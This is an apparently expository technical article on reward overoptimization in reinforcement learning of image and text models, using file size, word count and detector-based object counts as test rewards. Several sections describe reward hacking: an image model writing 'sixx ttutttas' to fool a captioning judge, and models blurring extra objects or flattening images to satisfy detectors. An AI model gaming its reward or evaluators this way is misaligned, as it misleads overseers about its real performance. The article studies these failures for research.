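# File size, length and object counts as test objectives for studying optimization pressure

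## Rewards, policies and what it means to optimize too hard

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other media in response to a prompt. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of existing material, then often train it further to increase a score called the reward. The reward usually stands in for a quality that is harder to measure, such as helpfulness or beauty, and under enough optimization pressure a model can raise the score without improving that quality. To study this under controlled conditions, researchers use rewards that a short program can compute, such as the size of an image file, the number of words in an answer or the number of objects in a picture. They want to know what goes wrong as the pressure increases, and whether the same problems would occur with a reward learned from human judgements.

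### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and reward, treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible outputs y for each prompt x. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training. In the textbook setting, an agent repeatedly acts and observes the result. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on human preferences usually involves only one action. The prompt comes from a dataset, the whole answer counts as the action, and the model receives one reward at the end.

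That single move still consists of many small choices, and training adjusts how the model makes them. A language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A diffusion image model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) treat each of the 50 denoising steps per image as an action, because nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished image, while the probability of a single step has a simple formula.

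The reward R is a number attached to the finished output. A verifier, meaning a program or model that checks the output, returns it. When the verifier is a fixed program that uses no human label and no trained judge, the reward is a programmatic objective. In either case the usual way to raise the reward is to follow the policy gradient:

g = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A ]

Here aₜ is the choice at step t, and sₜ is everything that came before it. The term ∇ log π is the change in the model's parameters that would make the choice more probable, and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the rollout did than expected. Training samples a batch of rollouts, scores them, makes the choices behind the good ones more probable and those behind the bad ones less so, then repeats with the updated policy. The formula needs the reward's value but not its derivative, so a file compressor can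 serve as the verifier as well as a neural network can.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits how far one update can move the policy. It compares the probability of each choice under the new and the old policy and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The limit matters a good deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version with no limit averaged −0.39. PPO also needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, does without that network. It samples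 a group of G outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose the reward is minus the number of words, and four answers to one prompt run to 40, 60, 80 and 100 words. The mean reward is −70 and the standard deviation is about 22.4. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation would also be ten times larger. The advantages depend only on how the rewards differ within the group, so if all four answers had the same length, every advantage would be zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the prompt would contribute no learning signal. A run is saturated when nearly every output earns the same top reward.

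GRPO's standard loss averages over the tokens of each output, so each token of a long bad answer is penalized less than each token of a short bad one. *OR Else* (2026) cites earlier work that found this family of algorithms is biased toward longer responses and proposed a correction. When word count is the reward, some of the change in word count may therefore come from the algorithm itself.

### Drift from the reference model

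The reference model is the model as it stood before reward training. Researchers measure how far the policy has moved from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with y sampled from π

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Estimating it only requires sampling from the policy, computing each sample's log-probability under both models, and averaging the difference. If the policy produces only answers of a kind that made up 1% of the reference model's output, and keeps their relative frequencies, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the policy instead drops half of the reference model's output, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. The measure therefore penalizes lost variety much less than it penalizes outputs that the reference model would hardly ever give.

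Many training runs subtract this drift from the reward, which gives the KL-regularized objective:

maximize E[R] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of drift. PPO implementations for language models usually charge it token by token inside the reward, while GRPO places it in the loss; *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and sampled 64 outputs per question. The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

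π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

If the reward is minus the word count and β = 10, an answer's odds against one ten words longer rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. At β = 1 the factor is about 22,000, and the ideal policy gives almost only the shortest answers available. Two answers of equal length keep the odds they had relative to each other in the reference model. So for any β above zero, a run that abandons one of two equally rewarded styles has departed from the optimum of its objective.

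### Rewards learned from comparisons

No program can compute whether an answer is helpful. The standard substitute is a learned preference reward. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a model, generally a language model altered to output a single number r, to those choices. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

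Training the reward model lowers −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the collected pairs. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. A learned score of 3 therefore means little except in comparison with another score from the same model, whereas a file size of 40 kilobytes is meaningful on its own. The score is also a prediction fitted to the kinds of answers that annotators saw, and training a policy to increase it tends to produce other kinds.

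### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The proxy reward is the reward used in training. The true reward measures what the experimenter wants, and is recorded but not trained on. Goodhart's law concerns the relation between the two. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people put pressure on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

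*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the collapse. The examples below use a text's length as the proxy and its quality as the goal.

| Kind | Mechanism | Example with text length |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy equals the goal plus noise, and selection picks up both | The longest essays in a pile include good ones and merely wordy ones |
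| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship fails | Longer answers are better up to 300 words, but not at 5,000 |
| Causal | Somebody changes the proxy without changing what linked it to the goal | Well-informed writers write more, but padding an answer adds no information |
| Adversarial | Another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy | Contributors who earn by the word pad their articles |

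The different kinds of Goodhart effect change the true reward in different ways. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyze the regressional case, where the proxy reward is the sum of a normally distributed true reward X and independent noise Z that is either normal or tightly bounded. Each extra unit of proxy reward then brings, on average, Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) units of true reward, or half a unit if the variances are equal. The true reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy, on average, but never falls. If it does fall, either the noise breaks these assumptions or another mechanism is at work. Gao and colleagues attribute the declines in their own experiments mainly to the extremal kind. They did not expect adversarial effects because they considered the GPT-3-era models they used too weak for such strategies.

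In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. If very large discrepancies are not rare enough, optimizing the proxy can be counterproductive. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a statistician can correct for the regressional kind of Goodhart's law with Bayes' rule, but the extremal kind involves a sharp change that is hard to anticipate from ordinary outputs.

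A program can count words without error, which removes one source of noise, but only if the experimenter cares about nothing except length. If the goal is a good short answer, all four mechanisms can affect the gap between length and quality.

### Overoptimization, mode collapse and reward interference

Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. It differs from overfitting, in which the same measure improves on the training examples and worsens on new ones. An overoptimized policy may score very well on new prompts under the proxy reward. Mode collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few kinds of output. Reward interference occurs when one reward, or its learning signal, gets worse because another is trained alongside it.

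Black and colleagues trained an image model on prompts that asked for a given number of animals. A second model described each image in words, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt. The image model learned to write the number into the picture. One result has the words "sixx ttutttas" above a group of eight turtles. Here the proxy reward is the similarity score, and the true reward is whether the picture shows the right number of animals. The run is overoptimizing if correct counts become rarer while the score rises. A single picture cannot establish this, since it might also come from a model that could never draw the right number.

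Now suppose the researchers replace the describing model with a program that counts turtles perfectly, and the image model then draws exactly six every time, always in the same row on the same strip of sand. The proxy and the count they care about are both perfect, but the policy has collapsed. Suppose they then add a reward for small files. Smooth shapes and empty backgrounds compress well, so the turtles begin to merge, and the program counts only four. If a run without the file-size reward still produces six, the two rewards interfere.

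Diagnosing overoptimization requires a second measure tracked over training, diagnosing mode collapse requires many outputs from the same prompt, and diagnosing interference requires a comparison run without the added reward. In a small example of the first, Black and colleagues trained an image model on one learned reward and scored it with a separate predictor of aesthetic quality. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 reward queries. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the aesthetic predictor is also a learned proxy and does not measure whether the image has the right number of wolves.

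### Why use a reward that a program can compute?

With human preferences, the second measure is expensive. Gao and colleagues note that reliably estimating how often people prefer one answer to another takes many labels, that the differences are often small, and that tracing a curve means repeating the measurement at many points. They used a large reward model in place of human annotators to avoid this. Even with many labels, the true reward for a single output is usually unknown, because a comparison records which of two answers someone preferred without assigning a value to either.

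A programmatic objective gives each output an exact, repeatable value, and does so faster than human annotators could. The image runs of Black and colleagues got through 50,000 samples in about four hours. Researchers can therefore repeat a run with different random seeds, or continue well past the point of failure to see what failure looks like. File size has a further advantage. Captions rarely mention it, so a user cannot get a small file by asking for one in the prompt, and the experimenter can attribute a large change in size to the reward training.

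However, the program supplies only the proxy. A byte count measures file size exactly, but not whether the picture still shows a tiger. The experimenter has to decide separately what counts as damage and how to measure it, which is much easier for some programmatic objectives than for others.

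## Choosing an objective: what makes a programmatic reward informative

A reward that takes little compute can still make a poor experiment. It may give nearly every output the same score, or it may rely on a trained network whose errors are hard to separate from the effects of optimization. Experimenters can find most such problems before training by sampling a few hundred outputs from the reference model, scoring them and inspecting the highest-scoring ones.

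### Exact and detector-based rewards

File size is an exact reward because, with a fixed encoder and resolution, every image has only one size in bytes. Word count is also exact once the experimenter has set a rule for what counts as a word, such as whether "well-known" is one word or two.

Other rewards look just as mechanical but depend on a trained network. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied GRPO to an image model and trained it, among other tasks, to paint signs with a requested text. The reward was:

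r = max(1 − Nₑ/N_ref, 0)

Here N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text, and Nₑ is the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn the painted text into the requested text. The two strings can be compared exactly, but extracting the painted string from the image is inexact because it requires an optical character recognition (OCR) model, a network trained to read text in pictures.

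In *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one image scored only 0.50 out of 1 for text accuracy because its letters were too slanted for the OCR model, although people could read the words correctly. A model trained with the Flow-GRPO method drew large, upright letters instead, which scored 1.0 but crowded out the rest of the picture. Wang and colleagues also showed 21 people sets of images from the untrained model and three trained ones. On text accuracy, 83% of the votes were ties between the trained models, although their OCR scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. On general quality, the untrained model won 33% of the votes and the model that scored 0.95 won 8%. The last part of the rise in OCR score therefore had little to do with whether people could read the text.

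A trained detector or text reader normally gives the same image the same score each time, so rewards based on one are repeatable, but they are not exact. They are also not strictly programmatic, even if a fixed program computes the reward from the network's output. When the score rises, the images may have improved, or they may only have become easier for the network to process.

### Graded and pass/fail rewards

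A pass/fail reward is 1 if the output meets a condition and 0 if it does not. A graded reward also separates near misses from bad ones, and the difference matters most early in training. Suppose a prompt asks for four giraffes and GRPO samples four images, which show three, three, five and six. Under a pass/fail reward all four score 0, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing. Liu and colleagues used a graded reward for counting:

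r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

N_gen is the number of objects in the image and N_ref is the number requested. The four images now score 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, and their advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Training makes the image with six giraffes less likely, even though none of the images has the requested number.

*TISE* (2021), a set of measures for evaluating image models, already used a graded score for counting, the root mean squared difference between the requested and detected numbers of objects over 1,000 captions.

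When a prompt asks for four giraffes, the grading formula gives three and five the same reward, so the reward does not show the direction of the error. The reward also has no lower bound. An image with six objects scores −1 if the prompt asked for two, and one such image can dominate the standard deviation of its group and shrink the differences among the rest.

Grading helps little if the reference model never comes close. Black and colleagues found that their base model had a zero success rate on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". They judged that such a prompt would hardly ever improve if trained alone, and attributed its improvement to what the model learned from easier prompts in the same run. Before studying one hard prompt in isolation, an experimenter should check that some of its samples receive higher rewards than others.

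### Tied outputs and saturation

Programmatic rewards differ in how many outputs get the highest possible score. If the reward is minus the number of words, only the empty output does. If the reward is 1 for an answer of exactly 50 words, an enormous number of answers tie for first place. The same is true of a reward for pictures of exactly four giraffes, which may be in any pose, place or style. Tied rewards are useful for studying mode collapse because maximizing them does not require a policy to lose its variety.

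Any reward with a fixed maximum saturates eventually, and a pass/fail reward does so abruptly. Wang and colleagues ran the Flow-GRPO method with groups of 24 images, and a group has no effect on training if all its images get the same result. If we assume for simplicity that every image passes with the same probability, the chance of this is about one in eight million at a pass rate of 50%, 29% at 95%, and 79% at 99%. At a 99% pass rate, most of the computing time is therefore wasted.

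With this in mind, Liu and colleagues drew their training prompts from six kinds of task and set the proportions by how often the base model already succeeded. Tasks about the relative position of objects, on which it scored 24%, got seven shares, and counting tasks got five. Prompts for a single object got none, because the model already drew 98% of them correctly.

File size and text length also have natural limits, but a policy that starts from ordinary photographs or paragraphs is far from reaching them. These objectives are therefore better suited to experiments on heavy optimization pressure, where the reward must keep rising well after the outputs have started to get worse.

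### Degenerate outputs within reach

A degenerate output is a useless one that scores at or near the maximum, such as an empty answer when the reward is for short answers, or a picture of pure noise when it is for large files. To study overoptimization, the experimenter needs a policy that can produce such outputs. A language model can produce an empty answer by choosing the end-of-text token first. If the reference model does this once in a thousand answers, 50,000 rollouts will contain about 50 examples for training to reinforce, but if it does so once in a billion, they will almost certainly contain none.

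A graded reward can lead the policy there anyway, because each slightly shorter answer scores higher than the last. When Black and colleagues rewarded large files, their image model eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. They report on their project page that every objective they tried eventually destroyed the meaningful content of the images. They picked, by eye, the last checkpoint before each model deteriorated, which was enough for their purposes, but a study of overoptimization needs a measurement at that point.

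How quickly the policy reaches the degenerate output also matters. If it gets there within a few updates, the experimenter can compare the model before and after it broke but can't measure the decline in between. If the reward increases over many small steps toward that output, the experimenter can observe when each kind of damage begins.

### Conflict, indifference and agreement with quality

An objective conflicts with ordinary quality if the reward can rise only when quality falls. A reward for small image files does this once the expendable detail is gone, because shrinking the file further means removing detail that matters. The objective agrees with quality if improving one tends to improve the other, as when a reward for brevity removes padding from answers.

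Many objectives can be met with or without a loss of quality. In Liu and colleagues' sign-painting task, a run without a KL penalty reached a text accuracy of 0.93, but DeQA, a learned measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 3.66. With the penalty, accuracy reached 0.92 and DeQA stayed at 4.06. The two policies earned nearly the same reward, so the damage in the first run was a side effect of how training reached a high score, and a constraint could remove it with almost no loss of accuracy. When an objective truly conflicts with quality, a constraint can only stop the policy earlier or hold it to a lower reward.

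Before blaming a reward for damage, it helps to check whether undamaged outputs with the same score exist. If they do, the experiment is mostly about the training method and its constraints; otherwise, it is about the objective.

The table compares four common objectives on all six properties.

| Property | Small image file | Short text | String or format check | Object count in a generated image |
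|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the number | Exact, for a fixed encoder and resolution | Exact, for a fixed counting rule | Exact, if the output is text | A detector or a vision-language model |
| Grading | Graded to the byte | Graded to the word | Usually pass/fail | Either |
| Best output | Blank or almost blank images | The empty answer | Every output that passes | Every image with the right detected count |
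| Saturation | Late | Late, when answers are nearly empty | Often early | When almost all images pass |
| Degenerate output | A featureless image, reached in small steps | The empty answer, reached in small steps or at once | The bare string with nothing around it | Plain shapes that the detector recognizes, or a written number |
| Relation to quality | Conflicts once spare detail is gone | Agrees while there is padding, then conflicts | Mostly indifferent | Indifferent to everything except the objects |

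String and format checks are easy to write. For example, a program can check that an answer contains the word "therefore" or that it is valid JSON, a common data format. Both checks are exact, but a policy can satisfy the first with a one-word answer and the second with an empty pair of brackets. They are good for studying saturation and tied rewards but less good for studying gradual decline, since the reward stops rising as soon as the policy has learned to pass the check.

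### Counting in text, in rendered scenes and in pictures

Counting words, commas or bullet points in a text is exact because the program counts the same symbols the policy produced. An image model produces pixels, which don't mark where one turtle ends and the next begins.

A 3D program knows exactly how many objects are in a scene because it places them, but that count covers only the pictures it renders. A picture drawn by an image model comes with no list of objects. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, describe an earlier benchmark, DALL-Eval, whose developers fine-tuned image models on pictures from a 3D simulator and improved their performance to some degree. To check the pictures the models drew, DALL-Eval trained a detector for each of its tasks.

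The count stays exact if the policy writes the scene description and a fixed program draws it, but the experimenter then has to decide which objects to count. A description can list four cups when a viewer would see only three, because one is behind another, outside the frame, or the same colour as the wall. A renderer can output the number of visible pixels for each object, so the experimenter can close much of this gap with another exact rule. Rendered scenes are also useful for testing a detector against known counts before it becomes part of a reward, although good results on rendered cups don't guarantee good results on generated images of other objects.

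### How GenEval counts objects

Most recent work on counting rewards uses GenEval, a benchmark for image models by Ghosh and colleagues. It has 553 prompts in six categories. Eighty of them test counting, and each asks for a photo of two, three or four of an object. The objects come from the 80 classes of COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs that most object detectors train on.

To count objects, the program first runs Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO, which proposes objects in the image, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program then discards proposals below a confidence threshold and passes the image only if the number left equals the number in the prompt. The threshold is 0.3 for most tasks, but Ghosh and colleagues raised it to 0.9 for counting because the detector tended to report too many objects when a picture contained several of the same type.

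That adjustment made sense for a benchmark, but a policy trained with it as a reward can learn to blur extra objects. A fifth giraffe that the detector rates at 0.85 does not count, so a picture with four clear giraffes and a blurred one at the edge can get full marks for "four giraffes".

Ghosh and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. The program agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. When the annotators were unanimous, the program agreed with them 91% of the time. The program failed mainly on overlapping objects of the same kind, which the detector may merge into one, and on simple artistic images such as clip art, which look different from the photographs used to train the detector. The images in the study came from models that nobody had trained against the detector.

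### The written number

A vision-language model, which takes an image and produces text about it, can also do the counting. A run of this kind produced the eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written above them. LLaVA described the images, and its descriptions matched the lettering instead of the animals. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

The trick worked because the reward compared the prompt with a sentence about the picture, not with the picture itself. Drawing exactly six turtles was hard for a 2022 image model, but it could produce rough lettering, and even misspelled lettering was good enough. A detector that counts bounding boxes would probably have caught this particular trick, since written words would not increase its count of turtles.

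The experimenter can check for this weakness before training by taking images with the wrong number of animals, pasting the requested number onto them as text, and seeing whether the score goes up. If it does, training might find the same exploit. The test takes a few minutes and works on newer judges as well as LLaVA.

### Training against a detector

Liu and colleagues used GenEval's detector as a training reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model. The model's overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, and its counting score rose from 0.50 to 0.95. Some of this improvement was real learning about number. The model had trained on requests for two, three or four objects, but its success rate on requests for five or six also rose, from 13% to 48%. On the number questions in another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, its score rose less, from 0.59 to 0.68.

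The model reached a GenEval score of 0.95 both with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, its DeQA score, which measures image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the reward had risen with very little loss of quality or variety.

Wang and colleagues later found more damage when they applied the same method to another open model, FLUX.1-dev. By the time it scored 0.89 on GenEval, its images had become almost flat drawings. Despite this visible loss, a learned score for style fell only from 3.24 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, and one for coherence only from 3.62 to 3.51. A third score, for how well the image matches the prompt, went up, because a prompt like "a photo of two trains" includes no detail that the drawing could lack.

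Wang and colleagues also combined the GenEval score with the style and coherence scores into a corrected score, which peaked after about 100 hours of GPU time and then declined while the GenEval score continued to rise. This divergence is more informative than the position of the peak, because the formula for the corrected score is somewhat arbitrary and combines learned scores.

The two groups used different base models and checked for damage on different prompts. Liu and colleagues measured quality on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues used prompts from the training task. A policy could keep its ordinary style for rich prompts and draw flat pictures only where the detector's reward applied. Measuring quality on both kinds of prompt would show whether that happened.

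Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a different detector in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the image model Janus-Pro on a reward from Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text. The reward rose steadily while learned scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The scenes also became simpler, with the named objects at the centre.

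Hong and colleagues also tested the detector on 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, in which one image was sound and the other had visible faults such as duplicated limbs. Grounding DINO's reward was higher for the sound image in 46 pairs, higher for the faulty one in 13, and equal in the other 143 (71%). A reward with so many ties puts little pressure on the policy to draw animals with the right number of legs. However, the model's realism score on WISE, a benchmark with its own ratings, rose from 0.36 to 0.41 after the same training, so the decline depends partly on the measure.

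Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score to 0.97 with about a fifth of the training compute reported for an earlier method. They state that their changes to the training method do not eliminate reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, but their additional evaluations suggest that the gains did not come from increased hacking. These rewards are still used in *Flow-OPD* (2026), a successor to Flow-GRPO that trains on GenEval, OCR and PickScore, a reward learned from human choices between images.

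### When the detector falls behind

A detector can also become less accurate because image models change, even if no model is trained against it. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models and compared them with GenEval's scores.

| Model | GenEval score (%) | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
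| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The scores differ by at most about three points for the two oldest models, but by 17.7 points for Gemini. People judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct when the images were generated from longer, rewritten prompts, so the benchmark was nearly saturated even though its own scores suggested plenty of room for improvement.

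More recent results support this. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for controlling image models as they generate, had GPT-5.5 check 227 images that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct, including some from the counting task. This audit also has limits, since the auditor is itself a model and nobody checked the images that had passed. In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scores 0.89 on GenEval, less than the much older Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached after training on the benchmark's reward. The Boogu-Image developers no longer use GenEval as a main evaluation because it matches human preference poorly.

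If people accept 73% of FLUX.1-dev's images and the detector accepts 63%, the policy can gain about ten points of reward without producing any more correct images, by changing how it draws the already correct ones so that the detector recognizes them. This may account for some of the 28 points that Wang and colleagues' run gained, and for some of its flattening.

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a vision-language model that answers a separate question about each part of the prompt, and it asks for up to seven objects. It leaves more room for improvement, since human raters found that the best of eight models fully satisfied only 35.8% of the prompts. The new judge closely matches human verdicts, but Kamath and colleagues measured this on images from models that had not trained against it, and Ghosh and colleagues tested the original detector the same way. An experimenter who uses either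 one as a reward needs people to count the objects in random samples from the beginning, middle and end of the run. If the detector's count and the human count diverge during training, the policy is learning to satisfy the detector rather than to produce the requested number of objects.

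## Training an image model on file size

In the standard experiment with a file-size reward, Black and colleagues trained one copy of an image model to produce small JPEG files and another to produce large ones. The changes in the pictures follow largely from how a JPEG encoder works.

### What the size of a JPEG measures

A JPEG encoder first converts the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halves the width and height of the colour channels. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. With this halving, a 512 × 512 pixel picture has 4,096 brightness blocks and 2,048 colour blocks.

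Next, the encoder rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. The weight of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here f(x,y) is the pixel's value minus 128, x and y run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other frequency. F(0,0) is eight times the block's average. Weights with large u and v describe fine stripes and speckle. This step, the discrete cosine transform, discards no information, since the 64 weights can reproduce the block's 64 pixels.

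The loss comes from quantization, in which the encoder divides each weight by a step size from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. In the JPEG standard's example table, one of the lowest brightness frequencies has a step of 10 and the highest has a step of 99. A weight of 40 becomes 4 at the low frequency and 0 at the high one. The quality setting scales the whole table, and in common software a quality of 95 makes the steps about a tenth as large.

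Finally, the encoder lists the rounded weights from low to high frequency and stores them with an entropy code, which gives short codes to common values and to runs of zeros. A marker replaces the zeros at the end of each block. The file is therefore larger when more weights are nonzero after rounding and when those weights are further from zero.

A blurred lawn needs only a few weights per block, while fur and foliage need many. A sharp edge also needs many weights in every block it crosses, because a sudden jump in brightness is a sum of many waves. At a fixed resolution and quality setting, file size therefore measures the amount of fine detail and sharp contrast in a picture, whether the detail comes from whiskers or film grain.

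### The smallest and largest files

In a picture of a single colour, every weight except the average is zero. Each block's average is the same as its neighbour's, so the encoder stores a difference of zero. With the standard code tables, each brightness block takes 6 bits and each colour block takes 4. The whole picture takes 4,096 bytes plus a short header, compared with 786,432 bytes for the raw pixels.

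The opposite extreme is strong noise that varies from pixel to pixel. If the brightness values are independent and have a standard deviation of 50, each of the 64 weights also has a standard deviation of 50, because the transform preserves the sum of squares. At quality 95 the rounding steps for brightness run from about 1 to 12, so few of the weights round to zero and the entropy code saves little space.

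The formula predicts that, if nothing stops them, runs that reward small files will end in a blank image and runs that reward large files will end in static, whatever animal the prompt names.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

File size changes in jumps, so a tiny change to the pixels usually leaves the number of bytes unchanged. The reward's derivative is therefore zero wherever it exists, as Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) point out in *ReDiF*. Training cannot follow the slope of such a reward, so the model has to learn from comparisons between finished images.

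The method of Black and colleagues, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), assigns the result of that comparison to the separate denoising steps. At each step the policy has the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy image xₜ. Its action is the slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁. The network proposes a mean μ, and the sampler adds random noise of a fixed size σₜ:

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = Normal(μ(xₜ, t, c), σₜ²)

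Only the last step earns a reward, r(x₀, c), so the policy gradient becomes

g = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

For a normal distribution, ∇ log p is (xₜ₋₁ − μ)/σₜ² times the derivative of μ, and xₜ₋₁ − μ is the noise that the sampler added at that step. The update moves the mean of every step toward that noise if the finished file is smaller than usual, and away from it if the file is larger. All 50 steps receive the same credit, including those that had no effect on file size, so the useful changes only add up over many images.

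This gradient is valid for only one update per batch. To get several updates from the same images, a second version of DDPO multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio as PPO does. It clips to between 0.9999 and 1.0001, instead of the usual 0.8 to 1.2. Tighkhorshid and colleagues use the same range and explain that it is narrow because one update to the shared weights changes the probabilities of all steps at once. They add that clipping limits the size of each update but not the total distance, so a few hundred small updates can still move the policy far from the reference model.

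### The setup of the 2023 experiment

Black and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image model released in 2022. They trained only its denoising network and left the text encoder and image decoder unchanged. The prompts were the names of the 398 animals among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every image was 512 × 512 pixels. The reward was the size of the image's JPEG file, negated in the run that trained the model to produce small files.

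Each iteration sampled 256 images and, in the clipped version, made four updates with 64 images each. A run of 50,000 images therefore has about 195 iterations and 780 updates, and each prompt comes up about 126 times. Training used no KL penalty.

DDPO normalizes rewards separately for each prompt. If zebra pictures average 120 kilobytes with a standard deviation of 20, and pictures of polar bears on snow average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, then a 100-kilobyte zebra and a 60-kilobyte polar bear both have an advantage of +1. With one average for all prompts, nearly every polar bear would count as a success and nearly every zebra as a failure, even though the policy does not choose which animal to draw. An iteration of 256 images cannot include all 398 prompts, so DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt across iterations.

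Using guidance in sampling but not in training can degrade the images, whatever the reward. Stable Diffusion normally makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and guidance exaggerates the difference between them by a fixed weight. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction with the prompt, performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round of training. They suspected that each update made the guidance weight unsuitable, which spoiled the samples for the next round. They solved the problem by using the combined prediction in training as well as in sampling. They demonstrated it with a simpler training method than DDPO, but Tighkhorshid and colleagues describe a related error for methods that clip a probability ratio. If guidance is on during sampling but off during the update, the ratio differs from 1 before any training. An experimenter whose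 images deteriorate almost immediately should rule out this mismatch before blaming overoptimization.

### How the images changed

When trained to produce small files, the model removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. When trained to produce large files, it added high-frequency noise and sharp edges. The animals were still recognizable at this stage, but with further training they no longer were. Black and colleagues show this for both directions on their project page.

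The order makes sense given how the encoder works. Suppose a picture takes 100 kilobytes, spread evenly over its blocks, and the background fills two thirds of it. Making the background uniform cuts the file to about 36 kilobytes without changing the animal. Nearly all the remaining bytes then encode the animal, so any further saving has to come from its fur, its outline and eventually its shape. Plain backgrounds are probably also easy to find, because the reference model already produces some and training only has to make them more common.

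Black and colleagues took the paper's example pictures from checkpoints just before each model deteriorated, which they picked by eye, so the pictures show how much a policy could change while still drawing acceptable animals. The graphs plot only the reward, so they don't show whether some of the 398 animals failed long before others.

### Comparison with a weaker optimizer

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which is close to ordinary training of an image model. The policy generates images, and the developers train it to reproduce them, giving each image a weight that grows with exp(β · r), where r is its reward. A simpler version keeps only the images above a reward threshold and weights them equally. Both versions treat the finished image as a single action, so they have to approximate its probability.

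DDPO earned clearly more reward than weighted regression for the same number of reward queries when the objective was small files, large files or aesthetic quality. The clipped version of DDPO did slightly better than the version with one update per batch, and the two kinds of weighted regression performed about equally.

The methods also differed in how often they collected new images. Weighted regression gathered 10,000 at a time, so a run of 50,000 images had five rounds. Black and colleagues varied the number of rounds to separate this effect from that of the training formula. Smaller, more frequent batches improved the results up to a point and then made them worse, and weighted regression never matched DDPO.

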